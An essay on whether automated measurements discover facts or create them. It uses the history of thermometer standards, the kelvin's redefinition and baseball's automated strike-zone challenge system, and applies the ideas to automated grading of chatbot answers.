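# Do automated measurements reveal facts or create the results they record?

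## What a measurement is and how an instrument can make its own result

Philosophers broadly agree that measurement means interacting with some part of the world in order to represent an aspect of it in abstract terms, usually as a number, but they don't agree on much more. Eran Tal points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* that this definition also fits a good deal of ordinary seeing and describing, which nobody calls measurement. It may also exclude measurements of things like the average household, which is not an actual household. In automated measurement, an instrument such as a thermometer, a camera or a piece of software carries out most of the procedure. People set it up, and it then returns scores without anyone judging the individual case.

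Suppose a program rates a chatbot's answer for quality on a scale from 1 to 10 and returns an 8. The program may have measured, more or less accurately, a degree of quality the answer already had, as a ruler measures the length of a table. Or the score may result from the designers' choices. They picked features that software can detect easily, and a different weighting of those features, just as easy to defend, would have produced a 5. Most real scores are probably a mixture, so the important questions are how much each contributes to a given score and how anyone could tell.

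### From the idea to the number

In ordinary speech, the word "score" blurs together four things. The construct is the property the score should represent, here the quality of an answer. The instrument is any fixed procedure that turns an observation into a score, such as a thermometer, a formula or a test suite. The reading is the result the instrument gives, here an 8. The outcome is the claim about the world that someone draws from the reading, here that the answer is good.

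In Tal's account, a reading (digits on a display, or marks on a questionnaire) describes the instrument, while an outcome describes the object being measured. An outcome typically comes with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as a mass of 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. Inferring an outcome from a reading takes assumptions. Someone who measures with a metal rod has to correct for the rod's expansion in warm weather, using a theory of how metals expand. Two people can therefore get the same reading but defend different outcomes if they disagree about what disturbed the instrument.

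Other choices come before any instrument exists. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt Adcock and Collier's social science framework for evaluating AI systems. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Their worked example is the amount of text in a system's output that demeans social groups.

The background concept covers everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. Researchers systematise it by narrowing it to an explicit definition. They might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and draw on sociolinguistics for patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They also state how the patterns add up to the concept, here by summing the occurrences. To build the instrument, they decide whether to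 hire sociolinguists, members of the three groups or cheaper crowdworkers to do the counting, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilot studies and fix a rule for adding up the results. Applying the instrument to a sample of outputs gives the measurements. In this scheme, the construct spans the background concept and the systematised concept, and operationalisation is the step from the systematised concept to a concrete instrument.

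Keeping the levels apart helps to locate a fault. Wallach and colleagues imagine someone noticing that the chosen patterns leave out common slurs. A text full of slurs but with no animal comparisons would then score zero, and better training for the annotators would not help, because the definition is at fault. If the annotators overlook animal comparisons, the definition can stay the same but the guidelines need work. The separation also affects who gets a say. When nobody writes the definition down, the choices about meaning are built into the instrument, and engineers have access to them but the people whom the text demeans mostly do not.

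### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree. Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning given to a score. A fully reliable instrument can still have almost no validity.

An automated grader could compare two answers to the same question and always pick the longer one. If one answer gave the boiling point of water at sea level as "100 degrees Celsius", and the other spent ninety words on the history of steam before giving 90 degrees, the grader would pick the wrong answer every time, even over a thousand runs. Its results would be perfectly consistent, but they would measure length rather than correctness. A second grader that counted characters instead of words would agree with the first on nearly every pair, and anyone who looked only at the agreement would mistake it for independent confirmation.

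Good answers are often longer, since completeness takes words. Over a large collection, the length grader's verdicts might therefore match those of careful human judges well enough to look credible. In the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist who works on the theory of testing, points out that if correlation were all that measuring required, everything would measure everything else to some extent, and every test would be valid. The correlation between length and quality also lasts only until somebody starts writing long, empty answers.

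### Realism, operationalism and coherentism

Realists hold that a good reading gives the approximate value of a property that exists independently of the measurers' beliefs and methods. Their best argument is that scientists work hard to reduce error and regularly replace a method with a more accurate one. If a quantity had no value apart from the procedure, it would be hard to explain what scientists were getting closer to. Realism also offers a simple explanation for why quite different methods often give similar results, which is that they respond to the same facts.

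Even if the realist is right that a true value exists, nobody can step outside all instruments and theories to compare a reading with it. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) illustrates the circularity with the example of mass. To test a theory of mass, physicists need a reliable way of measuring mass, but to check that a method is reliable, they need to know how mass relates to force and motion, which is what the theory describes. This hardly matters when measuring the length of a table, but when measuring the quality of an answer, it is unclear whether there is even a single property that could have a true value.

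Operationalism avoids the circle by denying that there is anything further to compare a measurement with. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, proposed it in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains its origins in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman's laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All the known gauges failed there, so he had to devise new ones before he could say what the pressure was. Einstein's work on simultaneity also motivated him. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to be simultaneous, and Einstein showed that this had no fixed meaning until somebody specified how to judge it. Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length by measuring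 rod and length by light signal are strictly two concepts, which share a name for convenience as long as the numbers agree wherever both methods work.

This is a good discipline. Bridgman warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", and we easily extend a word like "intelligence" or "quality" from the tasks on which somebody measured it to tasks on which nobody has. As a theory of meaning, though, operationalism faces an objection that Chang credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies. If the method defines the concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. The length grader becomes a flawless measure of quality, because quality now means whatever the length grader rewards. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end and that science would lose the unified account it aims at. Agreement between two procedures would also mean little.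 In *Operationism again*, C. D. Green compares such agreement to a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly both reading 37.

Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A milder version survived in psychology, where researchers use operational definitions as provisional tools. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger operationally as the time since the last feeding, but he never denied that hunger is a feeling.

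Coherentists, among them Chang and Tal, accept this circularity and argue that it does no harm. Bridgman noticed, for example, that physicists use clocks to establish the laws of nature and trust clocks because of those same laws. Nobody started from a perfect clock, because astronomical timescales came first. When metrologists (specialists in measurement standards) designed Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale now used to set clocks worldwide, they were careful to keep it compatible with the astronomical scales while reducing the uncertainty. Chang calls each such round an epistemic iteration, which respects the inherited standard and also corrects it. Over many rounds, people work out together what the quantity is and what counts as measuring it, as they did in the long dispute over which fluid to use in thermometers.

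This seems the best description of how physical standards improved. Its weak point is that agreement between instruments is only good evidence to the extent that the instruments are independent. The word-counting grader agrees closely with the character-counting one because both measure length. According to Tal's survey, the assumptions behind a measurement must therefore also fit the background theory of the quantity, which gives some assurance that the instruments capture the intended quantity. Physics has such theories, but for many other constructs there is little theory to fit. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can become stable through repeated correction as clocks did, since what should count as well-being is partly an ethical matter and varies with context. The quality of a chatbot's answer looks closer to well-being than to time in these respects.

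### Whether the attribute has to exist

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, has its own version of this argument, about what makes a test "valid". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. In the dissertation, Borsboom admits to not seeing how "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" could both be true. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, and validation is the work of finding out whether a test is valid, which researchers can do well or badly. The view also holds that validity does not come in degrees, because how precisely a test measures its attribute is a separate matter.

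The definition's main appeal is that it rules out mere correlation, but the length grader is still a problem for it. If a writer's thoroughness makes an answer longer, then quality causes some of the variation in the grader's verdicts, and the grader seems to meet both conditions even though nobody would want to use it. Borsboom and colleagues tell researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the score, which would show that this grader only counts words. But somebody still has to decide which causal routes are acceptable, and the two conditions do not settle that. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi examines several such accounts and argues that all of them fail, because different research purposes need different things from an instrument.

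Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the non-existent*, asks whether a test is useful in a stated context before asking whether the attribute it is meant to measure exists. Suppose a company runs a customer-satisfaction survey to decide whether to change its service. The company can check fairly easily whether the survey did its job, since profits either rose as its designers promised or did not. It is far harder to establish whether each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction, and the company doesn't need to know. Researchers can then build theories about what several useful tests have in common, and conclude that an attribute exists only if those theories explain enough. This approach keeps claims in line with the evidence, but a useful test may work for reasons unrelated to the attribute it is named after. Borsboom and Keith Markus have argued elsewhere that if validity no longer depends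 on truth, it loses its connection to reality.

The two camps are to some extent answering different questions. A company can use a satisfaction survey without believing that satisfaction exists as a quantity. But someone who concludes from a score that an AI system has a trait such as honesty is claiming that the trait exists, and the score's usefulness does not justify that claim. The debate continues. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (2026) separates a test's validity potential in the abstract from the realised validity of particular scores, which allows a sound test to give invalid scores on a given occasion. This distinction matters for automated graders because people who have checked a grader in one setting readily use it in others where they have not.

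### Four ways to make a result

An instrument can make its own result by definition, when its procedure defines the word for what it measures. Until 1960 a metal bar served as the standard metre, so nobody could have discovered that the bar was slightly shorter than a metre. Choosing a standard doesn't always define the concept, however. Tal notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* that people need an agreed way of applying a concept to apply it consistently, whether or not the agreement settles what the concept means.

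Making by rule happens when an institution decides that the reading counts as the outcome. If an examination board sets the pass mark at 50, a candidate who scores 49 fails, however much they know. This differs from definition because there is a separate fact, the candidate's knowledge, which the mark might misstate.

An instrument can make its own result through reactivity, in which measuring a thing causes it to change. Borsboom observes that rods do not react when physicists lay them end to end, whereas people tend to change their behaviour once they know that someone is measuring them. Institutions do the same, as law schools did in response to published rankings. Zhao retells Scott's example of German foresters who standardised their methods for calculating the yield of commercial timber. They then seeded, planted and cut to make the forest itself easier to count, which made their figures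 fit it very well.

An artefact is a pattern in the scores that comes from the instrument rather than the thing measured. If chatbots grow wordier each year, the length grader will show a steady rise in quality that never happened. The choice of instrument can also produce artefacts. According to lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), AI has made new measures easy to build, so a researcher can search through many ways of representing the same reality. A researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that shows the hoped-for pattern.

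These four need different remedies. A better instrument removes an artefact but not reactivity, because a reactive measurement may already be accurate. A more accurate mark does not overturn a rule unless the institution agrees to consider the mark.

### Three questions to ask of a score

Coherentists test a result by checking whether it survives a change of instrument. Realists do too, since a real property should show up by more than one route. The check works only if the new instrument differs from the old one in the respect under suspicion. A character count is not a useful check on a word count, since both measure length, but a reader with an answer key is. When a result fails to survive, one of the instruments may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things under one name, as Bridgman would have assumed from the start.

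Whether a reading can be wrong, and who can show it, depends on the kind of measurement. Where the procedure defines the word, a reading can be wrong only if somebody failed to follow the procedure. Where an institution has made a rule, a reading can be wrong about the underlying fact and still stand. In other cases, it depends on who has another way to check the thing measured, and the time and standing to object. Anyone with a reference book can show that the length grader was wrong about boiling water. If it had been comparing two poems, it would be much less clear who could show an error.

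Another question is whether the thing would have been different if nobody had measured it. A table has the same length whether or not anyone measures it. For people and institutions the question is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without the measurement. The best evidence usually comes from comparable cases that were not measured or did not know about the measurement. The question has to be asked separately because a score can do well on the other two questions even when the measurement changed the thing being measured. In the German forest, a second surveyor would have counted the same trees, and anyone who doubted a figure could have walked the rows and checked, but the rows would not have been there without the counting.

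## Thermometers that disagreed

Temperature is a good first case because we measure it so well that few people suspect a kitchen thermometer of creating the result it shows. Yet well into the nineteenth century, good thermometers disagreed with one another, and nobody could prove which was right.

To make a thermometer, an instrument maker filled a narrow glass tube with a liquid, marked its level as 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divided the length between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers made this way all agree at 0 and 100 because they are calibrated at those points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, contains Chang's table of readings between the two points. Each row gives the readings of three thermometers under the same conditions.

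| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The obvious objection to using water in a thermometer, that it shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, already depends on trusting another thermometer to show where 4 °C is.

Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026). Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually used the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, as the fixed point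 instead of the water itself. Chang comments that if good fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured". The experimenters chose the vessel and the pressure, but not the resulting temperature of the steam.

### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the difficulty with the middle of the scale the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). It has four steps:

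1. An experimenter wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the experimenter infers it from something observable, Y, here the height of a column of liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. No experiment can establish the form of f, because that would take values of both Y and X, and X is the one that is missing.

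The equally spaced degrees on the glass rest on a guess about f, that temperature rises in proportion to the liquid's height. This guess can be true of at most one of the three liquids in the table, and it may be true of none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly until people choose a standard fluid by convention.

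De Luc thought he could reach X another way. A mixture of equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point ought to be exactly halfway between them, whatever any thermometer showed, and other proportions would give the other points. He published the results in 1772, using a scale with 80 degrees between ice and boiling water, so the true halfway point was 40. Mercury stood at 38.6 there, olive oil at 37.8, alcohol at 33.7 and water at 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. By his own test, mercury still did not expand quite uniformly, since its level changed by 5.3 degrees over a five-degree step near boiling and by 4.6 near freezing.

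The method assumes that a given amount of water needs the same heat for each degree of warming. Checking this would mean comparing the heat needed to warm water from, for example, 20 to 21 degrees and from 80 to 81, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. Theories of heat, most of which treated it as a fluid called caloric, didn't settle the question because they implied opposite corrections to De Luc's calculations. John Dalton argued in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink when mixed, which reduces their capacity for heat, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's 1803 version of the caloric theory implied that it was cooler.

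Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the answer in 1821. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the free caloric in each molecule. Laplace argued that the pressure P is proportional to ρ²c² and the temperature T is proportional to ρc². Dividing one by the other removes c and leaves P proportional to ρT. So at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, and the air thermometer is the true one. Physicists still accept this proportionality for an ideal gas, but they have abandoned caloric, so Laplace's derivation can't justify it.

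### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, published his own comparison in 1847. He required much less than De Luc had, only that thermometers of the same type agree in the same conditions. If they disagree, that type can't be accurate, whatever the true temperature is. Chang calls this requirement comparability.

Regnault found that mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed when checked against an air thermometer. At 150 °C on the air thermometer, mercury in crystal read 150.40 and mercury in ordinary glass read 149.80. At 350 °C they read 360.50 and 354.00, a gap of 6.5 degrees. They differed because the glass expands along with the mercury, and each kind of glass expands differently. He then compared two air thermometers, one filled with air at a pressure of 763 mm of mercury and the other at 583 mm (both at 0 °C). Up to about 340 °C, their readings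 never differed by more than 0.29 degrees.

Regnault's test showed that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals but, as Granados Mateo says, did not prove that it was correct. The test's advantage over De Luc's method, which depended on an assumption about water, was that it needed almost no theory. Regnault mainly assumed that a real physical property has one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that nobody could accept as real a temperature that violated it.

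A test that assumes so little may not single out one type of thermometer. Two types could each pass and still disagree, or every type could fail. Something like this happened on a small scale when Regnault filled a thermometer with a sulphurous gas. Its readings drifted away from those of the air thermometer, by 2.95 degrees at about 320 °C. So air thermometers are comparable, but gas thermometers in general are not, and the result depends on what one counts as a type. Physicists set that gas aside because it was close to condensing. That is a good reason, but it comes from a theory of gases, so the choice of thermometer still relied on some theory.

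### Thomson's two scales

By 1848 the air thermometer was the accepted standard. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, welcomed this as a practical solution but still regarded the scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" because it depended on the behaviour of one substance. He wanted a scale defined without reference to any substance.

Thomson based his temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A heat engine does work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to space the degrees so that a unit of heat passing down through any one of them would yield the same work.

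Carnot's theory treated heat like the water in a mill, which all comes out at the bottom. James Joule persuaded Thomson that some of the heat turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson adopted a new definition. The ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat that it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

An engine running between boiling water and melting ice takes in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it gives out, and turns the other 100 into work. If the temperatures of the ice and boiling water are set 100 degrees apart, as before, they are about 273 and 373 degrees above absolute zero.

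The change of definition greatly reduced the air thermometer's error, though the instrument had not changed. According to tables in NYU's notes on a later chapter of Chang's book, a reading of 200 °C on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180 on the 1848 scale. On the 1854 scale, the air thermometer was about 0.2 degrees out at 200 °C and 0.41 degrees out at 300 °C. The close agreement was deliberate, as Thomson and Joule knew how closely the air thermometer tracked the relevant property of heat engines and picked the new definition as "a more convenient assumption".

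Neither definition depends on a particular substance, and both put all temperatures in the same order. In modern terms, the 1848 scale is roughly a logarithm of the 1854 one, because on the later scale a fixed amount of work per unit of heat corresponds to a fixed ratio of temperatures. The choice between them looks like a convention, much as Mach would have said.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule needed a way to apply the definition. They forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, while a real gas usually cools a little. The amount of cooling shows how far a thermometer filled with that gas departs from the absolute scale. But they had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the correction relied on the instruments it was meant to correct.

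A method of 1887 associated with Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier deals with this problem by successive correction. It writes the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small correction. The physicist first estimates φ by assuming that the air thermometer is right, which is nearly true, then uses that φ to recalibrate the thermometer and estimates φ again with the better instrument. If the corrections keep shrinking, the procedure settles on a stable scale. Physicists have to check that this happens for each gas, since an absolute temperature should be the same whichever gas is in the bulb. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction.

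### Fixing a constant

Until 2019 the definition of the kelvin still depended on a substance. One kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature of water's triple point, at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist. Metrologists now define it by setting the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, to exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Laboratories had to measure the Boltzmann constant before anyone could fix its value. *The Boltzmann Project* (Fischer, Fellmuth and colleagues, 2018) explains that the advisory committee on thermometry set two conditions. The combined value had to have a relative uncertainty below one part in a million. It also had to rest on at least two fundamentally different methods, each with at least one result whose uncertainty was below three parts in a million, because a single method might contain a hidden error that repeating the measurement would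 not reveal.

The main method used sound. The speed of sound u in a simple gas obeys u² = γkT/m, where m is the mass of a molecule and γ is 5/3, so laboratories could find k from the frequencies at which a gas-filled metal cavity resonates. Several European teams used cavities they had developed together, which is a reason not to give their agreement too much weight. Another method found the density of helium from its effect on a capacitor and gave k = 1.3806482 × 10⁻²³. A third method used no gas. Heat makes the electrons in any resistor move randomly, which produces a tiny fluctuating voltage whose average square is 4kTRΔf, where R is the resistance and Δf is the range of frequencies measured. A Chinese and American collaboration recorded this voltage for 100 days and got 1.3806497 × 10⁻²³. These two values differ by about one part in a million, which is less than the uncertainty of either.

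Fixing k moved the uncertainty to the triple point of water. The *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), the official guide from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), still puts the triple point at 273.16 K, but now with an uncertainty of 0.0001 K. If the laboratories made a small error in measuring k, later measurements will show that the triple point is not quite 273.16 K, but they will never show that k is wrong.

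### Which reading fits

For an operationalist, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure two different quantities. That view fits the table of disagreements, but it fits less well with how people responded to them. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of kilns, far above the range of any mercury thermometer, by how much small pieces of clay shrank. By Bridgman's rule he had a new concept and no reason to connect it with the old one. Yet he went to some trouble to convert his degrees into Fahrenheit, using a piece of silver whose expansion overlapped both scales. According to NYU's notes on the episode, Chang takes this as evidence that "temperature" already had a meaning at kiln heat before anyone had a good way to measure it there.

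Coherentism describes the history better. Wedgwood's conversion put the melting point of silver at 4717 °F, while most rival methods gave between about 1700 and 2200. (The modern value is about 1763.) Chang argues that each rival was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's clay and that their strength lay in agreeing with one another. Claude Pouillet relied on similar agreement when measuring low temperatures in 1837. A thermocouple, which measures temperature by an electric current, put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, though none of these instruments had been independently validated.

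Chang resists the realist explanation that these instruments agreed because they all responded to a real temperature. He holds that absolute temperature has no "real" values until someone succeeds in connecting its abstract definition to physical operations, and that progress can't mean getting closer to a truth that nobody can inspect independently.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the coherentist history but rejects this conclusion. He argues that measuring differs from classifying. Biologists who find that guinea pigs are unlike other rodents can redraw the boundary of "rodent". Someone measuring with numbers can't make that kind of adjustment, because the distances between numbers are fixed in advance. Regnault could not redescribe 360.5 and 354 as the same reading, so he had to look for instruments that agreed more closely, and he could find them only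 if there was something stable to measure. Isaac's example of success is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance. Early in the twentieth century, physicists got similar values from the jittering of tiny particles in water, from charged oil drops and from the blue of the sky. By 2014 they had measured it to nine significant figures. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals "fixed points", stable features of the world that would survive a change of theory, and that the pattern of distances between them is also objective.

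The first half of that conclusion seems right, and the Boltzmann measurements are a very good example. A gas-filled cavity and a noisy resistor have very little in common, but both measurements rely on the theory that connects temperature with the energy of moving particles. Their agreement therefore supports the value of k more strongly than it supports the theory. Physicists may also have produced the agreement by discarding whatever disagreed, as with the sulphurous gas. The 2017 calculation of k left out two recent results, but it did so because their uncertainties were too large.

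The second half is harder to accept as it stands. The steps from 0 to 100 °C and from 100 to 200 °C are almost equal on the 1854 scale, but on the 1848 scale they are 100 and about 80. Both scales use the same fixed points, so the world determines the distances between temperatures only after somebody has chosen a principle for spacing the degrees. Coherentism can then be true about how people arrived at the scale while realism is true about most of what they measure with it.

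### The three questions

Early thermometers gave different readings for the same temperature, except at the two points where their makers had set them to match. The order from cold to hot was still the same from one instrument to another. Now that the scale has a defining principle and a century and a half of corrections, methods that rely on quite different physical effects give the same numbers too.

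Thermometer readings can be wrong. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120 °F and remarked that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. But his mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40 °F, and a different kind of thermometer could have shown the mistake. Some values, though, are fixed by rule. ITS-90, the international scale that laboratories use for everyday calibration, assigns exact temperatures to a list of melting and freezing points. BIPM keeps these values unchanged while the scale is in force, even if research shows that they are slightly off, but it also publishes the estimated differences from true thermodynamic temperature so that users can correct for them.

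Measuring a temperature hardly changes it. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, and a smaller thermometer cools it less. Without thermometers, mercury would still freeze in a Siberian winter, and melting silver would still take a hotter fire than melting tin. But nobody could say how many degrees hotter until someone had decided which differences in temperature count as equal.

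## Baseball's automated strike zone

Thomson could choose how to space degrees of temperature because the physics allowed more than one spacing. Baseball's rule-makers faced a similar choice when they automated the strike zone, and some of them have explained their choices to researchers.

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, who stands beside a flat slab called home plate and tries to hit it. The batter may also let the pitch go by. An umpire crouching behind the plate then has to decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible region above the plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. If it did, the umpire calls a strike. If it missed, the umpire calls a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base without hitting anything. (A swing and a miss is also a strike, but nobody has to judge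 where that pitch went.)

Baseball originally had no called balls or strikes. According to Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, a team that was ahead could stall until dark by throwing pitches nobody could reach or by declining to swing at good ones. Rule-makers introduced balls and strikes in 1864 to stop this, so the strike zone originally stood for a pitch that a batter could fairly be expected to hit. The rulebook later gave the zone physical boundaries. The 1996 version runs from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, with the batter in a hitting stance, and covers the whole space above the plate. The rulebook also made the umpire's judgement final. In an old joke that Wang and colleagues retell, one umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and a third says they "ain't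 nothin'" until he calls them.

### The challenge system

Since the start of the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, have been able to appeal ball and strike calls to an automated system. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the pitcher, catcher or batter can challenge a call by immediately tapping their cap or helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the challenge fails.

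Twelve cameras in each ballpark track the ball, with a margin of error of about one-sixth of an inch, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026). The technology, Hawk-Eye, was already used for line calls in tennis. Its software finds the ball in images from several cameras, fits a path through the successive positions and calculates where that path crosses the zone. An animation of the pitch then plays on the stadium screen, and the call stands or changes.

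The automated zone is a flat, upright rectangle at the middle of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and reaches from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches it. For a batter 72 inches tall, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, a height of 19.1 inches. League data show that the zone umpires had been calling reached from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height at its tallest. For the same batter, that is 17.4 to 40.0 inches, a height of 22.6 inches. The gap is much smaller if the umpires' figures refer to the centre of the ball, which can pass 1.45 inches outside the rectangle while the edge of the ball still touches it. An MLB official told Wang and colleagues that the new zone was only slightly smaller than the old one.

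In the first season, players made 10,557 challenges, about 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the umpire, according to an Associated Press report on the news site KSL. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, and batters won 49%. Players challenged only a small share of calls and picked the ones they thought were mistaken, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate on all calls. Before the season, a common estimate was that umpires called about 94% of pitches correctly.

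### How the league chose the zone

MLB settled on this rectangle after seven years of trials, mostly in the minor leagues. The first, in 2019, used a three-dimensional zone like the one in the rulebook, and players complained about curveballs. A curveball drops so steeply that it can clip the front of the zone and be out of it by the middle of the plate. That pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires almost always called it a ball. One official told Wang and colleagues that umpires had warned that if they called such pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league replaced the solid zone with a flat one, first at the front of the plate and later at the middle, where most of these curveballs miss the zone.

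Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reported that officials also lowered the automated zone after players found it taller than they had expected. Wang and colleagues pieced together the successive settings from press reports. The settings for a 72-inch batter are shown below, along with whether each would make a strike of a hypothetical pitch over the plate whose lowest point is 38 inches off the ground.

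| Setting | Bottom (inches) | Top (inches) | The 38-inch pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: 28% to 56% | 20.2 | 40.3 | Strike |
| 2022: 27% to 51% | 19.4 | 36.7 | Ball |
| From 2024: 27% to 53.5% | 19.4 | 38.5 | Strike |

In 2023, between the last two settings, the league tried basing the zone on the batter's stance, as the rulebook does. But the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, where the rulebook puts the top edge. Officials also worried about the reliability of the data, so they went back to standing height, which the system could handle. They chose the percentages of that height to make the game more entertaining. MLB wanted more balls in play, with fewer strikeouts and walks, but shrinking the zone to cut strikeouts produced more walks. The final setting was a compromise that slightly reduced strikeouts in testing.

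The shape of the zone affects the calls even if the machine applies it perfectly. South Korea's top league has used an automated system for every pitch since 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, used more than a million pitches to separate the effect of removing umpires' discretion from the effect of imposing a new zone. They found that the system redistributed strikes, because its zone scales with the batter's height and treats every pairing of pitcher and batter alike.

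### Position, zone and call

People can dispute where a pitch was, what the strike zone is, or what the call is. The ball's location is a physical fact, which the cameras estimate with some error, much as a thermometer estimates a temperature. The zone is a definition, so nobody could discover that its top is really at 54% of a batter's height, though people can reasonably argue that 54% would make a better game. The call is a ruling, which has force because the league has decided that the cameras' reading, or in most cases the umpire's judgement, settles the matter.

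The rules create the result here, so a call can be wrong about the ball's position and still stand. Mookie Betts of the Los Angeles Dodgers began a playoff series in 2026 by striking out on a pitch that the Los Angeles Times described as clearly outside. Betts looked astonished but did not tap his helmet to challenge the call. Hawk-Eye tracks every pitch, but its measurement had no effect without a challenge, so the strikeout stood.

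Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". They compare the machine to the umpire for whom a pitch is nothing until somebody calls it. This seems right about the zone and the call, but not about the pitch's position. If someone knocked a camera out of line and the system started placing every pitch two inches too far left, engineers would repair the camera rather than conclude that the strike zone had moved.

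Before 2026, UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, compared their calls with a flat zone at the front of the plate. Its analysts knew that this was not necessarily the true zone, so they counted a call as wrong only if it was almost certainly wrong. The website's *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) calls the challenge system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is" and adopts the league's zone with no tolerance. The analysts estimated that dropping the tolerance would turn another 1.5 pitches in every 100 into errors, and that judging earlier umpires by the new zone would lower their scores by about another half a point. An umpire who made exactly the same calls on the same pitches could therefore score about two points lower, as an artefact of the new standard. The website left its older seasons on the old scale and warned that comparisons over time would be difficult.

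The old tolerance allowed for doubt about the strike zone, but it also happened to cover doubt about the ball's location. The league's definition removed only the doubt about the zone.

### The error that the animation leaves out

Two Cardiff University sociologists, Collins and Evans, had raised this problem in tennis long before. Their 2008 paper, *You cannot be serious!*, discusses a shot by Rafael Nadal that an official called out in the 2007 Wimbledon final. Nadal challenged the call, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm. His opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire to turn the machine off.

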